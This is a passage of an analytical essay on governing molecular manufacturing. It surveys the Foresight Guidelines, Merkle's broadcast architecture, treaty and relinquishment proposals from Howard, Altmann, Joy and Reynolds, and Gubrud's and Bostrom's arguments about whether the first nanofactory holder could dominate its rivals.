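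The main technical rule in that version, draft 3.7, is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." The Foresight Institute listed several ways to achieve this. A machine could need an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, depend on outside transmissions for its instructions, or stop working on a fixed date. If it had to carry its own blueprint, the developer should encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error would make it unusable, which would prevent the machine from evolving.

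In Merkle's broadcast architecture, molecular constructors would depend on outside instructions. A conventional computer of ordinary size holds the blueprint and transmits the construction steps to a very large number of constructors. In his early design, the signals are sound waves, and the constructors get their energy from a chemical fuel around them. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, he called the constructors "gutless wonders", barely able to interpret a command such as "move your arm one nanometer to the left". They all receive the same commands, so they build identical products in step, which can include more constructors.

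A constructor that escaped down a laboratory drain would still have a working arm, but it would build nothing because it would have no blueprint and receive no commands. According to Freitas and Merkle, broadcasting the instructions also makes the replicating part smaller and simpler, and lets the operator switch every constructor to a new product by changing the broadcast. They pointed out that living cells use the same method. The nucleus sends chemical copies of its instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, which follow them to make proteins.

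The comparison with cells also shows the weakness of the broadcast architecture. Viruses reproduce by supplying ribosomes with their own instructions, and a thief with a stolen constructor and a transmitter could do something similar. Encrypted commands, which the Foresight Institute recommended, would make this harder, but a constructor that has to decrypt its commands is somewhat more complex. The broadcast architecture therefore protects well against accidents but less well against people who have the equipment and want to misuse it.

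The Guidelines were voluntary. The workshop modeled them on the US National Institutes of Health's 1970s rules for genetic engineering, under which private laboratories voluntarily submitted their experiments for review. The Foresight Institute suggested cheaper insurance for molecular manufacturing developers who complied. It wanted finished products to be freely available unless they threatened global security, but wanted to limit the means of developing new ones to "responsible actors" who had agreed to the Guidelines.

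In 2004, the Foresight Institute rewrote the rules as scorecards that developers could use to rate themselves. Neil Jacobstein, who had been at the original workshop, then revised them substantially in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006). He now followed Drexler and Phoenix's 2004 paper in treating products such as cheap conventional weapons, rather than the factories themselves, as the main risk of manufacturing.

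Design rules for replicators do little about such weapons. Jacobstein also conceded that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls, so he wanted monitoring and an "immune system" as well. He acknowledged that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had made it hard to get the Guidelines accepted. From 2005 the Foresight Institute also took part in international standards work on nanotechnology. *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* records that the standards committee's working groups dealt with terminology, measurement, health and safety, and materials, not with who may build an assembler.

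### Freitas's case against a general ban

In *Molecular Manufacturing: Too Dangerous to Allow?*, Freitas (2006) makes the best-developed argument for preparing defences instead of stopping research. He argues that attempts to block molecular manufacturing would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups who might otherwise develop defences, leaving the world with less protection against the same weapons.

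The Foresight Institute had made the first half of this argument when it said that a 100 per cent effective ban could in theory avoid the risks, but a 99.99 per cent effective one would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. A single violator might matter little with an ordinary weapon, but exponential manufacturing makes one far more dangerous.

Jacobstein supported this with the example of the treaty against biological weapons, which he said was being violated on a massive scale "even before the ink was dry". Restrictions on nuclear weapons had worked better, but they rely on controlling scarce fissile material. Molecular manufacturing would mostly use carbon, which is abundant, and this is a serious difficulty for any ban.

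There is weaker evidence that a ban would hurt defenders more. Freitas quoted Reynolds, who blamed an 1875 British act that barred private experiments with explosives and rockets for the fact that German missiles later fell on London "rather than the other way around". But the missiles fell about seventy years after the act, and the German rockets came from a wartime military programme. The ban on private experiments did not prevent the British government from having such a programme. The example shows at most that a country can fall behind in a technology it discourages.

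Freitas also opposed an unregulated race, and proposed banning the most dangerous kinds of manufacturing system while allowing the safe kinds under regulation that matched their risk. Societies already regulate explosives this way. Anyone can buy a highway flare, licensed professionals handle stronger fireworks, only military specialists have plastic explosives, and treaties limit nuclear explosives to a handful of states. For molecular manufacturing, he would prohibit replicators that can survive mutation, compete with living things for resources, or use living things as raw material.

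The 0.01 per cent who would ignore a general ban could ignore this narrower one too. But legitimate manufacturers lose almost nothing by obeying the narrower ban, so fewer people have a reason to evade it. Unlike a general ban, it also lets responsible groups continue the research needed for defences. Freitas expected some criminals and governments to break the rules anyway, so he wanted defences already in place and more monitoring to deal with them.

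He had first made these recommendations in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). "Global ecophagy" was his name for the gray goo disaster. He called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial life as nonbiological hardware, meaning machines that forage and replicate on their own, but he would have allowed computer simulations to continue. He also recommended infrared satellite surveillance and a long-term research programme on countermeasures.

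The satellites would look for heat from replicators. Freitas assumed that replicators would use about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of material they transformed. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would give off more heat and be easier to find. A government could start this monitoring with ordinary satellites, long before anyone could build a shield. But it would help little against a weapon that attacks a small target, because such an attack need not produce noticeable heat.

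### Joy's objection to the shield

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wanted humanity to give up the technology. He thought the defence could be as bad as the threat. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), he warned that Drexler's shield might develop an autoimmune disorder and attack the biosphere it was meant to protect. Later that year he told Freitas that a shield against global ecophagy seemed "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it."

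Like Joy, the novelist John Robert Marlow criticized active shields. He called them "seemingly suicidal" in Nanotechnology Now's *The Superswarm Option* (2004), though he admitted it had troubled him that he had nothing better to offer. He eventually devised an alternative, which he described as "in its own way, insane".

Freitas replied that without defences, offensive systems would achieve their purpose. He thought effective countermeasures were feasible, though they would take a great deal of work. He expected the defences people already have against harmful organisms to have mechanical equivalents at least as good. He noted that by late 2003 Joy himself wanted to "give the good guys a head start".

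This argument answers Joy only in part. It gives a good reason to research shields, since an attack with no defence might be worse than a risky defence, but it does not show that anyone could deploy a shield safely. Joy's later remark does not show that either, because a head start can be used for detection, medicine or inspection instead of a planet-wide swarm.

Jacobstein addressed the autoimmune problem more directly, agreeing that a sophisticated attacker might reprogram such a system to attack itself. He argued that the human immune system has the same fault and is still worth having, so engineers should build in several layers of security and keep improving them. But an autoimmune disease kills only one patient, and natural selection has had many patients to work on, whereas engineers would have only one biosphere in which to discover a shield's faults.

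The shield also conflicts with the Foresight Institute's own design rule if its machines can copy themselves in the wild, because the rule forbids such replicators. If the machines depend on broadcasts, an enemy can try to jam or imitate the signal. Factories could instead build the defenders beforehand, but then a fixed stock would have to contain an attacker that multiplies. Jacobstein favoured defensive machines that depend on outside control, which is the safer choice but makes whoever controls the signal very powerful.

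### What would restrain the leaders

A coalition that was first to have both assemblers and a defence against them could dominate others as well as protect itself. Drexler and Forrest trusted democracies with the lead partly because citizens and journalists can see what an elected government does. Yet the most important work would probably be secret. Forrest saw few options for supervising classified research and proposed a separate agency whose members would have security clearances and varied opinions. He wanted it to be independent because the US government had regulated itself badly in nuclear power and biological defence research. But the agency would check whether the research was safe and have no authority over how the coalition used the results.

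The coalition would gain economic power before it had the shield. Forrest warned that the owners of the secure factories would have "an instant monopoly on virtually every product", because almost nothing else could compete on price. He suggested running the factories as public utilities with fair access for individuals and companies. That might protect the coalition's own citizens, but foreign countries would have no right of access unless the coalition granted it. The Foresight Institute wanted governments that refused to follow responsible principles to have less access to the technology and its markets. This would give governments a strong incentive to behave well, but it would also let any coalition that defined "responsible" put pressure on them. Jacobstein later acknowledged that it would be difficult to agree on a definition.

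The plan's most reassuring feature is that the shield would protect everyone. Forrest imagined it defending Soviet, Chinese, American and European territory equally, whoever had built the attacking machines, and he expected this to make the world more stable. However, the defensive machines would have to be present on Soviet and Chinese territory. Machines that can find and destroy a hostile assembler there can also destroy a factory or a rival shield, so the system could be repurposed for domination. The governments could check for this if they all designed the shield together and each ran its own part, but a leading force that built it alone could choose whether to let them check.

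The coalition might also use the shield before any attack. Forrest suggested that it might suppress "certain machines or research efforts" because they violated safety standards. The coalition could then use the shield to stop a rival's research by writing standards that prohibited it.

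## The cases for treaties, for giving the technology up, and for open development

Some people in the debate opposed letting an administrator or a leading coalition hold molecular manufacturing on everyone else's behalf. Arms-control researchers looked for treaties that would bind the leading countries as tightly as the rest. Bill Joy wanted nobody to develop the technology. Glenn Reynolds wanted civilian researchers to develop it in the open, under light regulation.

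### Two drafts of an inner space treaty

In *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* (2002), Sean Howard, who edited the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, sketched two treaties on "inner space", his name for the world of atoms and molecules. He thought governments would have to choose between regulating nanotechnology and abolishing it, because no treaty could do both.

His regulatory draft adapts the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit and military bases on the moon. Every country could do research in inner space, but none could claim any of it. Governments would give up all nanotechnological weapons, supervise their private companies, pay for any damage they caused abroad and open all their facilities to inspectors from other member states.

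The rule against claiming inner space comes from a treaty about territory and would not prevent a monopoly on nanofactories. A country could dominate others without claiming to own any part of the molecular world, simply by having the machines when others did not. The draft declares that research should benefit all countries, but it does not require anyone to share nanofactories.

The abolitionist draft prohibits atomic and molecular engineering for any purpose. An Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology would monitor the whole world, inspect suspected sites on request and refer violators to the UN Security Council. The ban would cover much of the structural nanotechnology that governments already fund, and Howard accepted in a footnote that the same reasoning also supported abolishing nuclear energy and nuclear research. Few governments would agree to that. But compliance would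 be simpler to judge than under the regulatory draft, because any work at all would be a violation and inspectors would not have to decide what it was for.

Howard had doubts about this himself. He asked who would draw the line between defensive and offensive research, and how inspections could respect commercial secrets. He also pointed out that nobody could write precise rules for a technology that did not yet exist, and that rules written once it existed might come too late. He therefore asked only for talks to begin. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva had been free to discuss new weapons of mass destruction since 1978, but it had never taken up the subject.

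### What inspectors would have to find

Under the regulatory draft, inspectors would give "reasonable advance notice" of a visit, as they would for a moon base. A moon base cannot be moved before they arrive, and few countries could build one. Howard recognised that nanotechnology would involve far more facilities, of many more kinds. Nanofactories would be even harder to inspect because they are portable and can build their own replacements.

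Phoenix's point about smuggled factories applies to inspections too. Suppose a country has a thousand of his tabletop factories illegally and inspectors find and destroy 999. The remaining one could replace the others in ten doublings, which would take four to five days if the owner had enough power and raw material. The inspections would then have gained less than a week, although finding the same share of a country's nuclear warheads would be a very good result.

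Inspectors would also have no scarce material like uranium to track. In *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security* (2006), Thomas Vandermolen, a US Navy intelligence officer, thought the nearest comparison was with biological weapons, which are also easy to hide. But only certain kinds of organisation want biological weapons, whereas virtually everyone would want a nanofactory, since it could also provide clean water, housing and electricity.

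If a treaty allowed peaceful factories, finding a factory would not prove a violation. Inspectors would have to check what it had made and what it could make next, which depends on its lock and on the design files its owner has. Somebody can copy a file in seconds and hide it almost anywhere. A factory that made water filters during an inspection could make weapons after the inspectors left.

Large-scale production would be easier to notice. A thousand of Phoenix's factories together would give off about 200 megawatts of heat, which would be hard to conceal in one place. Inspectors might therefore detect a country building an arsenal even if they could not detect its first factory. But the country could spread the work over many sites, or keep one factory hidden until it was ready to begin. In the second case, other countries might have only days or weeks to respond. Such a treaty would give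 some warning but would not prevent a country from breaking out of it.

### Altmann's limits on weapons

In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005), Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the University of Dortmund, proposed limits on particular products instead of on nanotechnology as a whole. He found Howard's treaty idea "not very convincing". He wanted preventive arms control, in which governments agree to limit a weapon before any army has it. During the Cold War, governments had found it very hard to agree on reductions once they had deployed hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles and missiles with several warheads.

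The method starts with an analysis of what the technology could do and how armies would use it. Researchers then assess each use against a set of criteria. They ask whether it would undermine existing treaties, break the laws of war or help someone make weapons of mass destruction. They also ask whether it would encourage surprise attacks, arms races or the spread of weapons to more countries. The remaining criteria mostly concern peacetime dangers to people, the environment, political life and services such as water and electricity. If a use does badly, the researchers look for a limit that inspectors could check.

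Tiny armed robots do badly on nearly all of these criteria. They could serve as landmines but fall outside the legal definition of a mine because they move. Altmann thought that for at least a decade they would be unable to tell a soldier trying to surrender from one still fighting. An army could send them into a rival's territory in peacetime to wait beside its command posts, which would give each side a reason to strike first. Criminals could also use them, for example by sending one under somebody's door.

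A ban could have referred to the robot's weapon, its software or its degree of independence, but these are hard to see from outside. Altmann chose size and mobility, which an inspector can usually judge by eye. He applied the method in seven areas:

| Area | Proposed limit | Main way of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered sensors | No self-contained sensor smaller than 3–5 cm | Site inspections with magnifying equipment |
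| Conventional weapons | No metal-free small arms or ammunition, and no missiles shorter than 20–50 cm | Site inspections |
| Changes to the body | A ten-year moratorium on implants and other changes without a direct medical purpose | Inspections of clinics and surgical records, if needed |
| Armed robots | No reusable armed vehicles without a crew | Visual inspection and observation of exercises |
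| Very small robots | No mobile device under 20–50 cm, with exceptions for uses such as surgery and pipe inspection | Site inspections, including biological laboratories |
| Space weapons | A complete ban | Radar, telescopes and inspections before launch |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Keep the existing bans and make clear that they cover artificial agents | Existing chemical inspections and a new system for biological weapons |

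These limits are much more practical than a ban on working with molecules because they allow most civilian research and give inspectors something definite to measure. If governments refused to ban armed robots, Altmann wanted a human to make every decision to fire, but he admitted that nobody could verify this in advance because an army could easily change the software.

Altmann thought molecular manufacturing should be taken seriously as a possibility, but he left it out of the 2005 report for lack of space and dealt with it in his 2006 book, *Military Nanotechnology*. The limits fit it less well, because inspectors can enforce a limit on products more easily when an army needs years to set up production. An army with nanofactories could own no forbidden weapons and still make thousands of them soon after deciding to leave the treaty. It would want to test its designs and train soldiers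 to use them, which inspectors might notice, so the limits would still have some use.

Treaties also depend heavily on the leading country's cooperation. Altmann estimated that the United States was spending four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined. He argued that it could therefore hold back for a long time without falling behind, and that any weapons it did develop would reach its enemies through exports and imitation. If it refused, other countries could still agree on limits among themselves, as they had done with landmines. That might put some political pressure on the United States, but it would not stop a leader outside the treaty from dominating the countries inside it.

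### From inspection to a world police force

Altmann argued that controlling small and widespread technologies would require international inspections with powers like those people already accept within countries, where state inspectors may enter factories, examine accounts and investigate crimes. But armies rely on secrecy, and inspections thorough enough to find very small weapons would make it hard for them to function. If countries could be safe only with such inspections, they could no longer rely on national armies for their security. Altmann therefore wanted them to move step by step towards an international monopoly of legitimate force, with criminal law that applied to individuals.

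The physicist Mark Gubrud had already called for an integrated international security system in a 1997 conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He thought molecular manufacturing would make armed rivalry between sovereign states too unstable to continue. The two men's views are not entirely independent, since they wrote together on the military risks of nanotechnology in 2002.

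The argument is good if inspections would have to be that intrusive. But the plan was meant to restrain every country equally, and it would create one organisation that could overpower any of them. Courts, elections and a free press restrain the police in a democracy. Altmann wanted stronger international law, but he gave the idea only a few paragraphs and did not say who would command the force or who could dismiss its commanders. States could keep enough weapons to resist the force, but then the danger it was supposed to remove would remain.

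Vandermolen had the nearer-term goal of getting the United States to lead the creation of an international control organisation, which would develop and distribute CRN's locked nanofactories, with an emphasis on the poorest regions. He considered an American monopoly but rejected it because Europe, Japan, Korea, China and India were all doing relevant research, so a purely American project might lose to one that drew on scientists everywhere. He also expected a sole American "superpower" in molecular manufacturing to be deeply unpopular.

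These are reasons of prudence, and they would weaken if the United States got far enough ahead. The plan also relies on pressure. Vandermolen described the factories as a "very large carrot" that the organisation could use to discourage governments from starting their own programmes and even to make sure they met their citizens' needs. He mentioned Joe Haldeman's novel *Forever Peace*, in which the United States and its allies use access to such machines as leverage over poorer countries. He also considered making the factories depend on a special additive in their raw material, but thought this would make the material as valuable as oil and defeat the purpose of cheap supply.

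An incentive works only if the supplier can withhold it. Once a country relied on nanofactories for its water and medicine, a threat to cut off new factories or designs might be as effective as a military threat. The proposed organisation, with the United States in a major role, would therefore hold much the same power over everyone else as an American monopoly would, although more governments would share control. Vandermolen expected it to take years of diplomacy to create the organisation, while the technology might arrive in fifty years or in ten.

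He still preferred this to leaving matters to the market, which he compared to giving every country nuclear reactors and assuming that none would make a bomb.

### Joy's case for giving the technology up

Joy attacked Drexler's shield as part of a larger argument for "relinquishment" in his 2000 essay. He meant that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, at least for a time, and chemical and biological weapons had tended to require large operations. But Joy thought that with nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics, a small group might need only knowledge to cause mass destruction, and that self-replication would greatly increase the damage.

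If that is right, no treaty between governments can solve the problem, because the danger comes from people acting outside governments. Joy had also rejected a defensive shield, so the remaining option was to prevent the knowledge from being developed. He expected this to require verification like that needed for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale. He also wanted scientists to adopt an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath and to expose colleagues who broke it.

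Joy's main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Vandermolen quotes him calling it a "shining example". The decision shows that a powerful country can give up a whole class of weapon, but the Soviet Union secretly continued its own programme after signing the treaty that followed. The United States could tolerate this because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that gave up molecular manufacturing might have no comparable deterrent.

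Howard also cited scientists' opposition to the hydrogen bomb as a precedent. In 1949, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi sat on a committee that advised the US government on whether to develop the bomb. They called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", and Howard used the same words in his abolitionist treaty. Scientists can refuse to help, but these scientists could not persuade a government that feared the Soviet Union would go ahead, and both countries built the bomb.

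### The reply that research would move underground

Drexler had briefly tried relinquishment himself. According to *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds, 2003), he at first kept quiet about molecular manufacturing because he feared where it might lead. He then realised that if he could think of it, others could too, and later found that the physicist Richard Feynman had anticipated the basic idea decades earlier. He decided that the responsible course was to guide the technology's development.

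Reynolds shared Forrest's view that a ban would be hard to define and enforce. If lawmakers prohibited only assemblers, researchers could legally do nearly all the preparatory work and would have to hide only the final stage. If lawmakers prohibited the preparatory work too, they would cripple chip manufacturing and much of biotechnology. Officials would then have to approve every project close to what the ban covered, which would slow honest researchers without stopping those willing to break the law.

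The main tools in 2003 were computers and scanning probe microscopes, which laboratories often built for themselves, so an illegal project could pass for ordinary work in electronics or biology. Reynolds expected more distinctive equipment to appear eventually, but by then the project would be too far along for a ban to remain credible. Like the Foresight Institute, he argued that a nearly perfect ban could be worse than none.

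This reply to Joy's proposal is strong when the violator is a government, but weaker when it is a small group, the case that worried Joy most. Governments have money, secure sites and a military motive, and a hidden state programme could succeed while others kept their promises. Terrorists, by contrast, can obtain new means of mass destruction only by stealing from a well-developed body of knowledge and equipment, Howard argued. Altmann likewise thought terrorists were unlikely to develop such weapons themselves and would get them from countries that had developed them.

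Phoenix's estimates support the case for a ban in the early years. If the first nanofactory requires a programme costing billions of dollars, a small group will not build it. Small groups become dangerous after somebody else has paid for the development and the methods have spread. A ban observed by most advanced countries might therefore keep the technology away from them for decades, though less reliably as computers and laboratory tools improved.

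If relinquishment succeeded everywhere, nobody could use nanofactories to dominate others, which no other proposal can guarantee. But the loss would be great, since people would also give up the medicine and cheap goods. Joy accepted this loss, and Reynolds cites a newspaper report that Joy could imagine letting someone suffer to protect the group. If relinquishment failed, the power would go to whichever government was most willing to cheat. Enforcing relinquishment would also require inspectors with access to laboratories all over the world, and this inspectorate could become oppressive even if it never owned a nanofactory.

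### Reynolds's case for civilian research

Reynolds also examined a policy between prohibition and civilian development, in which governments keep the technology for their armed forces. They could draw researchers into secret programmes, restrict exports and pass a law like the US Atomic Energy Act, under which some information is secret from the moment anybody thinks of it. He thought this would appeal to military planners because steamships, repeating firearms and high explosives had given Western countries almost unchallenged supremacy in the nineteenth century, and molecular manufacturing might do the same for whoever had it in the twenty-first.

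Reynolds's examples from the atomic programme show how awkward such secrecy can be. One small company with no government contracts applied for a patent and learned that its invention contained a secret about making bomb material. The law then barred its staff from their own invention unless they passed security checks. In 1953, a scientist who had worked on the wartime bomb asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a safe to store calculations he had done on his own. He had no clearance, so producing them had been illegal. Reynolds expected more trouble of this kind with nanotechnology, because more people have the relevant knowledge and experiments are cheaper.

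He also thought secret military technology would be less safe, because fewer people would test it and find its faults. His political objection, the most relevant to domination, was that if the Pentagon alone controlled cures for cancer and ageing, it could offer them to its political supporters. A military monopoly could therefore threaten a country's own citizens, even if the army never used the technology against foreigners.

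Reynolds preferred modest regulation with plenty of civilian research, on the model of biotechnology. In the early 1970s, the American biochemist Paul Berg planned work with tumour viruses and the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some colleagues feared that the work might create an infectious form of cancer, and Berg agreed to wait. In 1974, leading scientists published a call for a moratorium on the riskiest experiments, and researchers generally observed it. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to work out safety guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health turned into rules for the research it funded. The agency relaxed the rules as experience showed that the early fears were exaggerated.

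For molecular manufacturing, Reynolds wanted safe laboratories, machines that could not reproduce outside them, licences for work with the riskiest devices, and some export controls. He relied most on professional ethics, arguing that a strong professional culture would make every researcher a kind of regulator who could notice misconduct that officials would miss. He admitted that licences would not stop determined offenders, just as restrictions on explosives do not stop people from making bombs out of fertiliser and fuel oil.

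He was wary of strict rules because they can defeat their own purpose. American law required such demanding standards for poisons in the workplace that the responsible agency had set rules for only ten of them. Tough standards for new cars encouraged people to keep older, dirtier ones. He concluded that regulators of nanotechnology should move in small steps and learn from experience.

The biotechnology precedent is good evidence about accidents. Berg and his colleagues all wanted to avoid spreading cancer, and they could begin with small experiments. But Reynolds himself wrote that the real problem with nanotechnology was abuse. Biotechnology is a much less comforting example of preventing abuse, since the Soviet weapons programme grew while the laboratory guidelines were succeeding. Scientists' professional ethics did not prevent it, because the scientists involved worked for the state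 that wanted the weapons.

Reynolds found it reassuring that many countries had possessed biological weapons for decades without making much military use of them. One reason may be that germs act slowly, are hard to aim, and can infect the side that releases them. Weapons from a nanofactory could be fast and precise, so armies might show less restraint with them.

### More's principle and open-source nanotechnology

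The philosopher Max More made a more general case for freedom to develop new technology in his Proactionary Principle, first published in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. He argued that those who want to restrict a technology should bear the burden of proof and count the benefits people would lose as well as the harm they might avoid. He also wanted restrictions to be proportionate to the likelihood and severity of the danger.

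More's principle is a useful corrective to arguments that consider only the risks. For molecular manufacturing, it would count against Joy's proposal, which would give up certain benefits to avoid a danger nobody can yet measure. But the same uncertainty makes the principle hard to apply, because if exponential manufacturing could give somebody a decisive lead within weeks, there might be no time to gather the evidence More would require before acting. The principle also concerns how much governments should restrict innovators, and it offers little guidance on what to do if one innovator becomes more powerful than the government.

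Open-source development addresses monopoly more directly. Anyone may read, copy and improve open-source software. Bryan Bruns explored how this might work for molecular manufacturing in *Open Sourcing Nanotechnology Research and Development*, a paper for a Foresight Institute conference in 2000. Reynolds cited it when he argued that open designs tend to be more reliable, because more people can find the faults. He suggested that an open approach might also make the machines harder to abuse, though he admitted it could conflict with other methods of control.

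Whether open development weakens the administrator's control depends on what is published. Volunteers could give away product designs, as Phoenix wanted, without weakening it, but publishing the factory's design would, because anybody able to build a factory could leave out the lock. Publishing the lock's design without the secret keys would help, since outsiders could then look for weaknesses and hidden means of access. But they could do little about a weakness in factories that people had already altered, whereas a software company can usually repair a fault after somebody exploits it.

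Openness would prevent one kind of concentrated power, which comes from being the only one who knows how to build a nanofactory. It would also reduce suspicion, since rival governments could see each other's progress. But it would give the same knowledge to the small groups that Joy feared, and people with equal knowledge would still have unequal resources. A village and a large country could download the same factory design on the same day, but the country would have far more energy and raw material to make copies of the factory.

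## Whether the first holder could dominate its rivals

The first country to have nanofactories would have an advantage even over rivals with more energy and raw material. Many people in the debate feared it could use this advantage to overpower them all. *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* (Kosal, 2014) quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said in 1995 that military uses of molecular manufacturing had "even greater potential than nuclear weapons to radically change the balance of power."

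The most detailed analysis of the danger is Gubrud's 1997 conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud asked whether any country could gain a lead large enough to let it disarm or coerce all its rivals before they could catch up. He thought it more likely that several countries would get the technology at about the same time, which he expected to be very dangerous too.

### Why a delay of hours could matter

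Gubrud used two ideas from Cold War strategy to argue that molecular manufacturing would make both arms races and crises unstable. An arms race is unstable if a country can gain a significant advantage by building faster than its rival, and a crisis is unstable if a country can gain such an advantage by moving first, for example by mobilising or attacking.

He supposed that advanced manufacturing machines might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. They would multiply until they ran short of energy or raw material, then build more specialised equipment to make the weapons. The whole build-up might take only a day. Since capacity doubles in each generation, a country that started one generation late would have about half its rival's force.

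If capacity doubles every T hours and one country starts L hours before an equally advanced rival, the ratio of its forces to the rival's is 2^(L/T) while both are still growing. With fifteen-minute doubling, a half-hour lead would give a ratio of 4 to 1, and a lead of two and a half hours would give 1,024 to 1. Gubrud thought that even a few-to-one advantage might be enough for a successful surprise attack.

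The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Phoenix's primitive factory needs nine to twelve hours to copy itself, so the same lead of two and a half hours would give a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1. If each doubling took three days because the factories had to build their own power supply, a country would need to start a month early to reach 1,024 to 1.

### How long the advantage would last

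The ratio stays constant only while both countries are growing. Once the leader runs out of resources, its rival begins to catch up. Suppose each country starts with one unit of capacity, doubles it every fifteen minutes, and has enough resources for about a million units (2²⁰). The rival starts two and a half hours after the leader.

| Hours since the leader started | Leader's capacity | Follower's capacity | Ratio |
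|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 6 | 1,048,576 | 16,384 | 64 to 1 |
| 7 | 1,048,576 | 262,144 | 4 to 1 |
| 7.5 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1 to 1 |

After seven and a half hours, the head start no longer makes a difference. If the follower had twice the leader's resources, it would be ahead by two to one fifteen minutes later. In the long run, the ratio of forces approaches the ratio of resources, so a head start is decisive only if the leader uses it in time. The leader in this example has an advantage of at least four to one for six and a half hours, and its commanders would know that they were about to lose it.

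Early nanofactories would probably run into the energy limit long before this. Gubrud expected the first systems to be slower and to use more energy than the advanced ones in his example. At Phoenix's estimate of 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, a country that could spare 100 gigawatts could make about 714 tonnes an hour, however many factories it owned. Its arsenal would then grow at a steady rate instead of doubling, and generating capacity would matter more than a few hours' delay. Starting two and a half hours early would put a country about 1,800 tonnes ahead of an equal rival, a lead of only about 12 per cent after a day.

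All of this assumes that both countries already have nanofactories. A country that gets them months or years before anyone else can build as much as its resources allow while its rivals still have none. The obstacle to domination is then the weapons its rivals already have, which for several countries include nuclear weapons.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter an attack

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Gubrud described several ways nanofactories could weaken deterrence. Machines could dig deep, dispersed shelters for a whole population in perhaps a few days. Factories could make small missile interceptors in almost any number. Devices the size of tiny insects could slip into a rival's territory in peacetime and disable its weapons at an agreed moment. Because governments usually tolerate spying, the rival might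 not treat the first devices it found as an attack, but Gubrud cautioned that they might be its only warning.

A nuclear power that had fallen behind could respond by hiding its weapons better, finding new ways to deliver them and building more. Gubrud estimated that China or India could have tens of thousands of warheads within about a decade using ordinary technology. Nuclear weapons might also be particularly effective against nanomachines, which are likely to be sensitive to radiation. He thought an arms race could produce arsenals of hundreds of thousands or even millions of warheads, along with weapons designed to make whole regions radioactive.

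The attacker has the harder task. Gubrud acknowledged that a defence against nuclear weapons must be nearly perfect because a single warhead can do unacceptable damage. The leader would also have to trust a system it had never tried against a real opponent. Gubrud therefore expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until the technology was very refined.

Most countries, however, have no nuclear weapons. The first holder could overpower them much sooner, unless a nuclear power protected them. It might dominate most of the world for years without ever being able to disarm its strongest rivals.

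Deterrence might also be unstable between two countries that both had nanofactories. Submarines have helped stabilise deterrence because they are hard to find, but enormous numbers of tiny sensors could find them. Gubrud imagined both sides filling the oceans and nearby space with small weapons until the two forces were thoroughly mixed. The more weapons there were, the closer each would be to an enemy and the less time an attack would take. The side that attacked everywhere at once could gain an advantage before the victim's signals could travel.

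### Why Gubrud thought a decisive lead was unlikely

Gubrud thought it "very plausible" that a country with a sufficient lead could disarm every potential rival, perhaps with few casualties if nobody used nuclear weapons. But he did not think it plausible that any country would ever have such a lead.

One reason was that universities and companies in many countries were already working on technologies that might lead to molecular manufacturing. He also expected success to cost much more the earlier a country wanted it, so that even an all-out American effort would gain only a few years, while rivals tried to catch up. And he doubted that leaders of a democracy would risk attacking a large nuclear arsenal, or start even a non-nuclear war without immediate provocation.

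The cost argument is weaker than it looks. Gubrud expected a mature system to produce an arsenal in days, and even the slower version, doubling every three days, would take only a few months. A lead of a few years would therefore leave enough time to build the weapons, unless most of it was taken up by getting from the first crude nanofactory to a refined military system. His conclusion depends mainly on that delay, on nuclear weapons and on the leaders' reluctance to attack.

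Governments could still act on the fear that a rival would gain a decisive lead, however unlikely that was. Gubrud called this fear "the most compelling reason to expect a nanotechnic arms race." Each country would develop the technology to keep any other from getting far ahead. A country that knew it had fewer resources might start building in secret, because a head start would be its only chance. A stronger country that discovered this might attack before the weaker one caught up.

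Gubrud's historical evidence was the period from the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 to the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. American forces stayed ready to strike first even after the Soviet Union could clearly retaliate. The most dangerous moment came soon after long-range missiles had cut the warning time to minutes. The period shows that a rapid change in weapons can frighten governments into taking great risks. But both governments avoided war, and he thought the certainty of destruction eventually made them more cautious. He doubted that nanotechnology would provide a similar certainty.

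### The argument over the first "nanopower"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was much more inclined to think that the first holder would win. In August 1997 he started a discussion on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for futurists, with a message titled *Hanson antiproliferation method?* He asked how to deal with the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including early nanotechnology, and suggested world government as one possible answer.

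Hal Finney, another contributor, predicted that the world would settle into stable regions separated by "war zones" where replicators fought. Bostrom replied in *Re: Goo prophylaxis* (1997) that the prediction assumed "the first nanopower won't obtain world dominion", an assumption he found very dubious.

Mark Grant (1997) answered in the same thread with two imaginary messages from the past, one making Bostrom's prediction about nuclear weapons and the other about gunpowder. He argued that when several groups can develop a technology, a balance of power soon forms, unless one group is already strong enough to stop everyone else's research.

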